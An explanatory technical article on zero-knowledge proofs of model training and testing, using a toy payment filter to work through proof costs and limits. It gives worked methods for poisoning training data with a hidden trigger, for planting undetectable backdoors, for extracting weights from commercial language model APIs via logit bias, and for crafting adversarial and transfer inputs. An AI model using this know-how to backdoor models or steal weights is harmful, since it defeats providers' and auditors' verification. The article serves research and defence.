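A zero-knowledge proof of training needs no tolerance and reveals neither the weights nor the data. The provider commits to the training data D as well as to the weights W, so there are two commitments, C_D and C. With Train for the declared procedure and z for its settings, including the random seed, the statement is:

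there exist D, W, r and r′ such that Com(D, r′) = C_D, Com(W, r) = C and Train(D, z) = W.

Most training consists of many small steps. Suppose the payment filter should give fraudulent payments a score of 8 and genuine ones −8, and each step shifts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error. With its current weights of (2, 1, 2, −12), the filter would approve the next record, a fraudulent payment with the inputs (1, 2, 3).

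- **Forward pass.** The score is 2 + 2 + 6 − 12 = −2, which is 10 too low.
- **Backward pass.** The gradient, here the rate at which half the squared error changes with each weight, is the error times the inputs: −10 · (1, 2, 3, 1) = (−10, −20, −30, −10).
- **Update.** The trainer subtracts a hundredth of the gradient, which gives the weights (2.1, 1.2, 2.3, −11.9).

The same payment now scores −0.5, so after a few more steps like this the model would block it. The prover has to show that each line of arithmetic is right and that the record belongs to the committed file and was next in the declared order. It then commits to the new weights, and the next step starts from that commitment.

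The backward pass works through a deep network's layers in reverse. Each layer needs two matrix products, one for the gradient of its own weights and one to pass the error back to the layer before. That is about twice the work of the forward pass, and the prover also has to account for all the intermediate values. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the matrix products with the sumcheck protocol and uses lookup tables for the nonlinear functions and their derivatives. The system, now called VeriLoRA, covers *low-rank fine-tuning*, which adapts an already trained language model by training small added matrices while the model's own weights stay fixed.

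Proving each training step separately would leave 300,000 proofs to check for a run of 300,000 steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that uses recursion to avoid this. Each new proof shows that the latest step is correct and that the verifier would have accepted the proof of all the steps before it. The final proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the run was. But recursion makes the attack by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov harder to rule out.

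For some models, the prover doesn't have to prove each training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves instead that the final weights lie close to an optimum, so the work of proving doesn't grow with the number of iterations. This makes most sense where the training error has a single lowest point, as it does for the payment filter if the records are varied enough. The gradient is zero there, so a small gradient at the committed weights shows that they are near it. A deep network's training error has many low points, and being near one of them is weak evidence of how the weights were trained.

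### What a long run would cost

Kaizen's preprint gives a proving time of 22 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights and 16 images per step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, from the later conference paper. VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments, with only one example per step. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about 1,000 times that of the training step itself.

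Researchers have also built proofs for *differentially private* training, which limits the influence of each example and adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one person. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) points out that a company might quietly reduce the noise to get a more accurate model. Black-box audits would not expose this, since *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that a training program can pass all of them and still output its whole training set when someone activates a backdoor. Confidential-DPproof, which *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes, lets an auditor confirm the promised privacy guarantee without seeing the data or the model.

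The last column of the table applies the reported rates to plausible training runs. For images, a run is 100 passes over 50,000 pictures, the size of a common training set.

| System | Model | Reported proving time | Time for a whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practical system (2023) | Logistic regression, 1,000 weights | 71 min, including commitments | 71 min |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression, 41,000 weights | 100 h, with the auditor online throughout | 100 h |
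| VeriDP | Private training, up to 11.2 million weights | 0.34–8.5 s per example on one CPU core | 20 days to 16 months |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million weights | 882 s per step | 8.7 years |
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning, 3–13 billion parameters | 278–803 s per example, including commitments | 32–93 days for 10,000 examples |

The VeriDP rates come from Xia and colleagues, and those for the two logistic regression systems from Liang and colleagues.

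Other systems prove training steps faster than Kaizen. zkDL took just under a minute per step for a network with 200 million weights when IACR (2023), the cryptologists' association, announced it. A later version of *zkDL* (2023) takes less than a second per step. At one second, proving the 312,500 steps of the image run would take under four days, though zkDL's networks are of a different kind. Xia and colleagues also list VFT, a system for fine-tuning that needs 17 to 31 seconds per step and combines the steps into one certificate.

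A trainer that has saved its weights could also prove many steps at once on separate machines, which can finish the proof much sooner. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the VeriLoRA run would cost roughly $1,900 to $5,600. It is therefore already affordable to prove that a bank's chatbot came from a declared fine-tuning run, and proving the training of a simple fraud filter is affordable too.

If proving a training run takes 1,000 times the computing of the run itself, proving a $100 million run that trains a large language model from scratch would cost $100 billion. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only a random sample of the steps. Before the run, the trainer commits to its data, starting weights and procedure. During the run, the trainer publishes hashes of many intermediate values, while an independent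 device records the traffic between machines, so the trainer can't invent a run that never took place. The auditor then picks steps and positions at random, and the trainer proves those in the same floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs used.

They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly because GPUs are slower when they have to give exactly repeatable results. If 1% of the entries in a result were wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would miss all the errors with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. But this is still a design, with 13 open problems, and it doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. They think it could lead to a working prototype in about 36 months. They say the riskiest problem is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass with at least a million weights. Kaizen has already done this in whole-number arithmetic,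 so the open part is presumably doing it in floating point.

Sampling works well for enforcing limits on how much computing a company may use, because breaking such a limit affects a large part of the run. It is much weaker against sabotage. If a trainer tampers with the weights at one step of a million-step run and the auditor samples 1,000 steps, the auditor has a 0.1% chance of checking the step that was tampered with.

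Trusted hardware would also need much less computing than full proofs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* uses a CPU enclave to monitor differentially private training on ordinary GPUs, with modest overhead. However, a provider that owns the machines could still attack the enclave.

### A faithful run on poisoned data

Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A proof of training does not detect poisoning, because the training procedure still runs exactly as declared.

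Suppose the payment filter gets a fourth input, which is 1 if the amount ends in 13 cents and 0 otherwise, and its weight starts at 0. An employee adds training records that look like the thief's payment, (4, 3, 2), but end in 13 cents and are labeled "genuine". The filter gives such a record a score of 3, but the target for "genuine" is −8, so the error is 11 and the first training step moves the new weight from 0 to −0.11. If the honest records keep the other weights from changing, the new weight settles near −11 after enough steps. The filter still gives the thief's payment of €400.00 a score of 3 and blocks it, but it gives a payment of €400.13 a score of about −8 and lets it through.

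Those steps all satisfy the relation, so the provider gets a valid proof. *ZKBoost* (2026) gives a proof of training for XGBoost, and its relation likewise covers only the algorithm, the committed data and the resulting model. XGBoost builds a model from many small decision trees and is popular for tables of records such as payments, so a real fraud filter would use something close to it.

The labels can even be correct. A gang could use its own cards to make odd-looking purchases with totals ending in 13 cents, then pay every bill. The provider would correctly label all of these purchases as genuine.

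Differentially private training offers some protection, because it limits how much any one record can change the weights. This helps less when an attacker can add more records.

### Vouching for data that nobody may see

Anyone judging the training data first needs to know which data the trainer used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways for an auditor to check this. The trainer hands over the data, the code and the saved weights, and the auditor tests whether they are consistent with each other.

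One test relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. For an example d and saved weights W, they measure memorisation as

M(d, W) = average error on unseen examples − error on d.

In their experiments with GPT-2 and other language models, M was highest just after the model had trained on d and then gradually fell. If M doesn't jump at the point where the trainer claims to have used certain data, the trainer probably left that data out. The auditor can run this test on a small sample from every part of the run, without repeating any training.

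Choi and colleagues also require the starting weights and the order of the examples to come from a random seed computed from the dataset, so the trainer can't choose either. This makes it much harder to invent false data that lead to the same final weights, because any change to the data changes the starting weights and the order. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computing for the run, and they caught all the forgeries published up to then.

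The method has no proof of security, and Choi and colleagues say that the auditor will almost certainly miss a change to only a few examples, which may be enough to plant a backdoor. The auditor also has to see the data and the weights, which a provider with a secret model may refuse to share.

Zero-knowledge proofs can keep both the data and the weights hidden. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the provider first commits to the data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the value of any function of them, and the provider proves that the answer is correct. For the payment filter, an auditor could ask what share of the records ending in 13 cents are fraudulent, but would only know to ask if they already suspected 13 cents. Asking for the same figure for all 100 possible endings would also expose the backdoor,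 but any simple table could miss a trigger that combines several inputs. Each answer also reveals a little about the data.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of the data. A random sample is enough. If the classifier would flag more than 1% of the records, a sample of 1,375 would have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing them all. But in a file of 10 million records, 1% is 100,000, far more than an attacker is likely to need. And because the classifier is public, the attacker can test the poisoned records on it first.

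The trainer could also prove where the data came from. A bank could commit to a list of its genuine records, and the trainer could prove that every training example is on that list without revealing which records it used. This would stop the trainer's employees from adding records of their own, but it would not stop the gang that pays its bills, because the bank would put those purchases on the list too.

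Hiding the training data therefore limits what anyone can verify. A proof covers only the properties someone thought to check, so it may miss a problem that a person reading the records might notice. Providers have good reasons to keep the data secret, since it may be private or valuable, and secrecy makes it harder for attackers to train a substitute model on it. As a compromise, a trusted auditor can read the data and sign C_D. The proof of training then links the signed C_D to the weights, so customers know that the model was trained on the file the auditor examined.

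### Testing the committed model

A customer may care little about the training as long as the model works. South and colleagues' certificates already let a provider prove its model's score on a public test, but the provider can train on the questions. zkLLMPoT, published in October 2026, prevents this through the order of the steps:

1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word, and which scores are acceptable.
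2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts.
4. The trainer runs the committed model on the texts and proves the score.

The statement being proved doesn't cover training, although the "PoT" in the name stands for "proof of training". Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't tie the weights to any procedure or data. The work required therefore doesn't depend on how long the training took.

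Reported proving times for a 512-token text are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights, which is done once per model, takes about two minutes per billion parameters. At 131 seconds per text, proving the results of a test with 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours on one GPU.

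Liang and colleagues got these figures by timing only the main operations, such as matrix products and softmax, and adding up the results. They used synthetic numbers of the right dimensions instead of a trained model's weights, and estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. A complete proof for a real model may well take longer. FlashProve's timings for complete proofs are better evidence that such tests are practical.

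The score can also measure fairness, but other systems prove more than a score. Confidential-PROFITT, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also describes, proves that a decision tree was trained under a fairness constraint, and keeps both the tree and the data secret. FairProof, a 2024 system for small neural networks, proves for a single decision how much another person's details could differ before the model would decide differently, allowing any value for protected attributes such as sex.

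A provider can prove robustness to adversarial inputs in much the same way. By the formula for the smallest alteration, the thief's payment is at a distance of 1 from the filter's boundary. To show that no change shorter than ρ gets the payment approved, the provider proves that

s(x)² ≥ ρ² · (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²),

which here is 9 ≥ 9ρ², true for any ρ up to 1. Deep networks have no such simple formula. Their provers have to rely on lower bounds, which generally become loose or very slow to compute as the network grows. Each certificate also covers only one input. And a thief would be glad to have it, because a short distance shows that a blocked payment nearly got through. The provider should therefore prove only that the distance exceeds some fixed minimum, or give the certificates only to an auditor.

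### Backdoors that no test can find

If one payment in a million triggers a backdoor, an auditor who tests the filter on 10,000 random payments has a 1% chance of including such a payment. More tests would improve the odds, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors escape any practical number of tests.

Their first theorem shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input to get whatever answer it wants. In their example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a dishonest company, which then sells applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change.

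The second theorem covers two relatively simple training methods that start from random features. With these methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this line of work to deep networks.

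A score from zkLLMPoT can't rule out such a backdoor, because the altered model gets the same score as an honest one on any questions the auditor can come up with. The theorems also limit robustness certificates. Suppose an honest training method gives perfectly robust classifiers, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them that gives every input an adversarial version. A fast and reliable certifier would have to reject the altered classifiers. It would then have to reject the honest ones too, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. Linear filters don't have this problem, because anyone with the weights can compute the exact distance to the boundary.

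Removing a backdoor without finding it is also difficult. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the first kind of backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the trainer's changes to the inputs are.

Proofs of training are more useful here than tests, because they prevent the trainer from editing the weights by hand after an honest run. They don't prevent the second kind of backdoor if the trainer chooses the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest.

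In a simple two-party version, the seed is computed modulo 97. The trainer commits to its data and to a secret number, say 58. The auditor then announces 71, and the seed is 58 + 71 = 129, or 32 modulo 97. Each party chose its number without knowing the other's, so neither could choose the seed. The proof of training must show that the starting weights, the order of the examples and any added noise all come from this seed. Choi and colleagues instead compute the seed from the data. This needs no auditor at that step, but it is weaker because a trainer who dislikes the result can change one harmless record and get another seed.

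If the error has a single lowest point, as with a simple filter, the data almost completely determine the final weights, so a proof in the style of Tan and colleagues could work without controlling the seed.

These methods work best when the customer chooses the algorithm and the data and buys only computing power. The provider of a secret model usually chooses both, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case open. An auditor would have to approve the training procedure as well as the data, because a declared procedure could contain a step that plants a backdoor.

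With the procedure approved and the randomness under control, poisoned data are the main remaining way to plant a backdoor, and the theoretical results for this case are more favourable to defenders. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender. When the rule was too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker couldn't train it into the model either.

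The result assumes that the defender already has the weights and a representative set of triggers. It doesn't cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised against a secret key. For the payment filter, an investigator would first have to collect many stolen-card payments that the filter had wrongly let through, and the thieves would already have the money from those payments.

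## Whether the weights stay secret

Buterin's proposal works only if attackers can't recover the weights. A zero-knowledge proof adds nothing to what the answers reveal, but the answers themselves can reveal a lot. Recovering the weights, or a working copy of the model, from a model's answers is known as *model extraction*. (A thief who breaks into the provider's servers or its enclave needs no answers, and a cheating user of some private-inference protocols gets more than answers.)

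### Solving for a small model

A linear model with d inputs has d weights and a constant, so d + 1 suitable answers determine it exactly. "Suitable" means that each answer adds an equation that doesn't follow from the others. The payment filter has three inputs, so four answers are enough. Suppose it returned its raw scores:

| Amount, payments, shop index | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −7 |
| 2, 1, 1 | −5 |
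| 1, 2, 1 | −6 |
| 1, 1, 2 | −5 |

The second payment differs from the first only in its amount and scores 2 higher, so the weight for the amount is 2. The other two rows give weights of 1 and 2 in the same way, and the constant is −7 − 2 − 1 − 2 = −12. A proof with each score would only confirm that the attacker's equations are right.

Returning a probability instead of a score doesn't help keep the weights secret. Logistic regression turns the score s into p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and anyone can reverse this by computing ln(p/(1 − p)). *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) reports that Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 how to recover the parameters of several kinds of model other than neural networks by solving equations. Tramèr's team also trained substitute models to match the original models' answers.

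If the filter returns only "block" or "approve", an attacker can search for the limit at which it starts blocking. With one earlier payment and a shop index of 1, the filter blocks amounts of €450 or more. With two earlier payments and the same index, the limit is €400. With one earlier payment and an index of 2, it is €350. These three limits determine the weights up to a common factor, which doesn't affect the decisions. For example, (1, ½, 1, −6) blocks the same payments as (2, 1, 2, −12). The attacker can find each limit between €0 and €1,000 to the nearest cent in 17 tries by halving the range each time, or all three in 51. In practice, each try is a real payment that changes the card's own history, so the attacker would need many cards.

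### Exact copies of neural networks

Many sets of weights can make a neural network compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the network's weight file but not its outputs. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) therefore aims to recover an *equivalent* network, one that gives the same output as the original for every input. It traces the extraction problem back to Baum in 1991.

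Most of these attacks target networks built from ReLUs, which turn negative numbers into 0. Such a network's output is made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4) and pass on three times the result. With x₂ = 1, the output stays flat until x₁ reaches 1.5 and then rises by 6 per unit. With x₂ = 2, the kink moves to x₁ = 1. As with the filter's limits, the positions of the kinks give the neuron's weights up to a common factor, and the slope gives the rest of what the attacker needs to copy the neuron's effect. A real network has many kinks, so the attacker has to work out which neuron causes each one, and then repeat this for the later layers.

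*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recounts how these attacks developed. In 2019, Milli and colleagues recovered a nearly bit-for-bit equivalent of a two-layer network from its gradients. In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues showed that attackers can estimate the gradients by comparing the outputs for nearby inputs. Others, including Carlini in 2020, extended the method to deeper networks.

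Recent work relaxes the conditions for these attacks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) uses only the class labels a network returns. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) targets convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker doesn't know. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) combines exact recovery with imitation to attack deep networks. Kurian and Aysu proposed what they called the first defence, which changes how the provider trains the network. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack on that defence.

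Researchers disagree about how well these attacks scale. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions earlier reports that the work needed for label-only attacks grows only moderately with network size. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that the fast attacks need high-precision models, typically with 64-bit numbers, and work only on relatively small or simple ReLU networks. The attacks don't apply to the larger convolutional models in that paper, which use 16-bit numbers. Precision matters because the attacker measures slopes by subtracting two nearly equal outputs, and a 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits.

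Language models are harder to extract exactly. Carlini and colleagues list several obstacles: these models take words as input, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts as they could with numbers, they contain attention and other parts that the attacks can't handle, they are far larger, and their services return outputs of limited precision. A small fraud filter has few of these protections, so exact extraction is a much greater threat to it than to a chatbot.

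### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues recovered just the last layer of several commercial language models. This layer turns a list of hidden numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. There are far more tokens than hidden numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

Suppose a tiny model has two hidden numbers, u and v, and gives three tokens the scores u + 2v, 2u and v. Three prompts produce these scores:

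- (3, 2, 1)
- (4, 4, 1)
- (7, 2, 3)

The last list is 5 times the first minus 2 times the second. Every further list will also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker learns that the model has two hidden numbers. The lists also reveal the layer's weights, up to an unknown 2-by-2 matrix that mixes u and v.

When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the number of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048, which is the model's width. The attack found the width to within 1 for five of the six open models they tested. For GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

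Commercial services didn't return full lists of scores, but some returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. A large bonus lifted any four tokens into the top five, next to the model's usual favourite. Subtracting the bonus gave the four scores relative to the favourite, and repeating this across the vocabulary gave the whole list. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested five of its models:

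| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

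OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can forbid customers from using the bonus and seeing log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing log-probabilities altogether does not stop the attack, because an attacker can adjust the bonuses until a different token ranks highest, which takes only 3.7 queries per score.

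The attack showed that secrecy can fail in a commercial product, but it revealed little of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, for example, a last layer of 32,000 by 4,096 weights would contain less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one.

### Good imitations

A rival doesn't need an exact copy. Carlini and colleagues distinguish *fidelity*, matching the original on every input, from *accuracy*, performing as well on a particular task. A merchant could record the payment filter's decisions on its own customers' payments and train a new filter on them. The copy might disagree with the original about unusual payments near the decision boundary and still catch as much fraud.

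*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) does this with commercial embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them. It trains student models, starting from the public text model BERT, to reproduce the outputs of paid models from OpenAI and Cohere accurately and at low cost. One student was trained on the outputs of both companies' models at once.

A provider can hardly stop others from training an imitation of its model, since any answer worth paying for is also a good training example. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether exact extraction adds much to the danger from imitation. For a provider that mainly fears competitors, it probably adds little. An attacker who wants gradients would also gain from an imitation, though its gradients wouldn't exactly match the original's.

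### Whether verifiability makes extraction easier

A verifiable service differs from an ordinary one in ways that could help an attacker extract the model. Its answers may be exactly repeatable, it may publish its architecture, and it guarantees that the answers all come from the same weights. No published experiment seems to compare extraction from the two kinds, so the effects below are inferences from how the systems work.

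**Exact outputs.** Ordinary services can give slightly different results when they repeat a computation, so an attacker has to average out the differences. A proved integer version always gives the same result, but it is also coarser. Solberg's Sable, for example, rounds the inputs of its matrix products to 8 bits, so a very small change to a hidden value often disappears. The attacks that look for kinks depend on such changes, so integer arithmetic may make them harder.

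Weights stored as whole numbers help the attacker in another way. An attacker who estimates a weight in the payment filter at 1.93, and knows that it is a whole number, can round it to 2. Carlini and colleagues suggest that something similar could remove the unknown matrix from their attack, because only one of the infinitely many candidates for the last layer would consist of permitted values. Finding that candidate is hard in general but might be easier in particular cases. This risk doesn't come from the proofs, since many ordinary services also store their weights in 4 or 8 bits.

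**Known randomness.** The seed that stops a provider from choosing its random numbers creates a more specific risk. Sable computes the seed by hashing a number the customer chooses together with the commitment, the prompt and the settings, so the customer can calculate which random number the model will use for each token.

Suppose a model is about to write "approve" with probability 0.62 and "block" otherwise. Sable divides the range from 0 to 1 between the two words and picks the one whose part contains a random number. If "approve" covers 0 to 0.62, then 0.5 produces "approve" and 0.75 produces "block". The customer can try seeds on its own computer until one gives the random number it wants, so each query can halve the range where the boundary between the words could be. Twelve queries locate the boundary to within one part in 4,096. If the customer didn't know the random numbers, it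 would have to count how often each word appears, and would need about 4 million queries for similar precision.

This does no harm in Sable, which is meant for public weights. In a closed model, the same rule would give customers much of the probability information that providers restricted after the 2024 attack, at least for likely tokens. Song avoids this in FlashProve-Next by committing to a secret sampling key, and warns that if the key leaked, every known answer could be used to narrow down the model's scores.

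FlashProve makes the model's architecture public, including its hidden width, which cost Carlini and colleagues $200 or more to find for each GPT-3.5 model. An attacker also needs the architecture to know which equations to solve. But an attacker may be able to infer the architecture even if it is hidden. Oh and colleagues trained thousands of small classifiers of handwritten digits, then trained another model to predict 12 properties of each classifier, such as its number of layers and training algorithm, from its answers to 100 queries. The predictions were 73% accurate on average, compared with 35% for chance. Specially designed queries raised the accuracy to 80%, but it fell to 40% when the queries were ordinary images and the classifiers returned only their top choice. These were tiny networks from a known family, so the results are weak evidence about large models.

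An attacker who combines many answers needs them all to come from the same weights. Suppose the provider of the payment filter changes its weights to (2, 1, 3, −12) after the attacker's second query. The last two scores in the first table are then −5 and −3, and the attacker's solution is (2, 2, 4, −15), which matches neither version. With proofs, the attacker can see from the commitment when the model changed and start again. If a provider retrains often, this may be the largest advantage verifiability gives an attacker.

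Proofs also restrict some defences. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding noise to the scores, but the provider could not prove that the committed weights produced a noisy score exactly. It would have to include the noise in the proved computation and keep the noise's seed secret.

### What repeated proofs reveal

Solberg's estimate that about 19,000 Sable proofs would expose closed weights comes from the spot checks on the commitment. Sable arranges the weights in columns of up to 2²³ values, and an error-correcting code doubles the length of each column. The result is 2²² groups of four values, and each proof reveals 153 randomly chosen groups. Any half of the encoded values is enough to calculate the whole column. Because some groups come up more than once, the expected share that a customer holds after T proofs is

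1 − e^(−153T/2²²),

which reaches one half at T = 2²² · ln 2 / 153, or about 19,000.

That is a small number for a commercial service. At Sable's speed for texts of 4,096 tokens, one GPU would produce that many proofs in about 20 days and cost about $1,200 to rent. Customers could also pool their proofs.

A single H100 would take almost five years to reach FlashProve's limit of 688,127 batches per commitment, but 600 GPUs proving everything that one busy server reads would reach it in about three days. Making a new commitment takes about 39 minutes, so the limit is mostly an inconvenience. However, an auditor's signature on the old commitment wouldn't cover the new one, so the auditor would have to sign again or the provider would have to prove that both commitments contain the same weights.

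Song removes the limit by checking the revealed positions inside the zero-knowledge proof, so the customer learns only that they passed. This still depends on using a new random mask for each proof, because a customer could subtract one proof from another that used the same mask and cancel the mask. Song therefore requires the provider to erase each mask after releasing the proof and never restore one from a backup.

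### Missing proofs, timing and size

A missing proof also leaks information when the failure depends on a model's hidden numbers, as with a payment whose score is very close to zero. Song calculates that even one such failure per 2²⁰ (about a million) responses is too many under the strict definition of zero knowledge. An attacker who sends 2²⁰ requests has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and can therefore do much better than guessing at telling this model from one that never fails.

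Telling two models apart is far easier than recovering their weights. Whether a proof arrives reveals at most one bit, while the 400 billion weights of Llama 4 Maverick, at 4 bits each, contain up to 1.6 trillion bits. Missing proofs alone would therefore not reveal a large model's weights, but they could reveal a smaller secret, such as the model's number format or how close two candidate answers were. Each bit matters more in a small model, such as a fraud filter.

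A provider can't fix the leak by reporting a failed proof as a technical outage, because the timing of the outage would reveal the same information. FlashProve-Next relies on its rounding limits to prevent such failures. But Song reports that measurements supported those limits in one configuration and contradicted them in another, so a provider would have to test the limits on its own hardware and software before relying on them.

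The time a computation takes can also reveal details of a model. Carlini and colleagues assumed that their attacker couldn't measure it, but they cite 2020 work by Wei and colleagues in which an attacker on the same server recovered the sizes of all of a model's hidden layers. Proof size can also help identify a model. Sable's proofs range from about 111 to 500 megabytes, depending on the model and the length of the text, so a customer who knows the length could narrow down the model.

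To remove these clues, Song's newer prover puts each proof in a container of exactly 8 MiB, and the verifier rejects any other size. The number of checks is always the same, and the provider releases proofs on a schedule that doesn't depend on the hidden computation. The timing of the answer can still leak information, because the server has to record data for the proof while it generates text. In tests with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, recording reduced throughput by 1% to 13%, depending on the workload. The secrecy of the weights depends partly on Song's assumption that this delay doesn't vary with secret values.

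## Crafting adversarial inputs against a model whose weights are hidden

Buterin's second objection was that attackers can often fool a model without seeing its weights. If that is easy, keeping the weights secret does little to stop adversarial inputs, however good the cryptography is. Most measurements of how easy this is come from image classifiers, because researchers can attack the same classifier thousands of times, with and without access to its weights.

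### One step with the weights

The payment filter gives the thief's payment of (4, 3, 2) a score of 3 and blocks it. In the first example, the thief looked for the shortest change overall. Most experiments on images instead limit how far any single input may move, and call the limit ε. The best single step then moves every input by the full ε, in whichever direction helps the attacker. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, give the formula for this *fast gradient sign method*, where L is the model's error on an input x with the correct answer y:

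x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

All three inputs of the payment filter have positive weights, so the thief lowers each by ε, and the score falls by (2 + 1 + 2)ε = 5ε. A step of 0.6 turns the payment into (3.4, 2.4, 1.4), which scores exactly 0. A slightly larger step gets the payment approved.

Attackers of deep networks change an input in many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time. Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, took 20 such steps against four classifiers of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The attack made all four classifiers mislabel every photograph used in the test, all of which they had previously labelled correctly.

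An ordinary image classifier is therefore almost defenceless against an attacker who has its weights. But the formula uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so an attacker without the weights doesn't have to recover them. The attacker only needs to know whether to raise or lower each input value, or most of them.

### Borrowing another model's gradient

An attacker can take these directions from a different model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a strict definition of a transfer attack, in which the attacker has full access to a substitute model and prepares the input on it without querying the hidden model.

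Suppose the thief has trained a substitute filter on other payment data, and its weights are (1.5, 1.2, 1, −9). Each weight differs from the real filter's but has the same sign. The substitute gives the payment a score of 2.6, and lowering every input by 0.71 brings that score just below zero. The same change lowers the real filter's score from 3 to −0.55, so the payment goes through.

The gradients of two deep networks are only partly aligned. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) cites a finding that the angle between them reliably predicts whether an attack will transfer. Attackers can make transfer more likely by preparing the input on several substitute models at once.

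Attackers can easily get a substitute model. For common tasks, they can download one that is already trained. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) describes two other methods, which are to train a substitute on the hidden model's training data or to send inputs to the hidden model and train on its answers. Papernot and colleagues used the second method in 2016 for their attacks on the Amazon and Google classifiers. In a 2017 companion paper, they also fooled a network hosted by the company MetaMind with 84% of their altered images.

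More recent transfer attacks are stronger. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) reports experiments with nine of them and 181 models. The best attack raised the error rate of ordinary classifiers from 6% to 98% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. On ImageNet, the error rate rose from 24% to 71%. The attackers sent no queries to the models they fooled, so a provider would have seen no sign of an attack until the altered images arrived.

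Transfer is less reliable for a *targeted* attack, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Juuti and colleagues describe transfer alone as efficient but often ineffective for targeted attacks. The distinction doesn't matter to the thief, because a payment filter has only two possible answers, and only one of them is wrong.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

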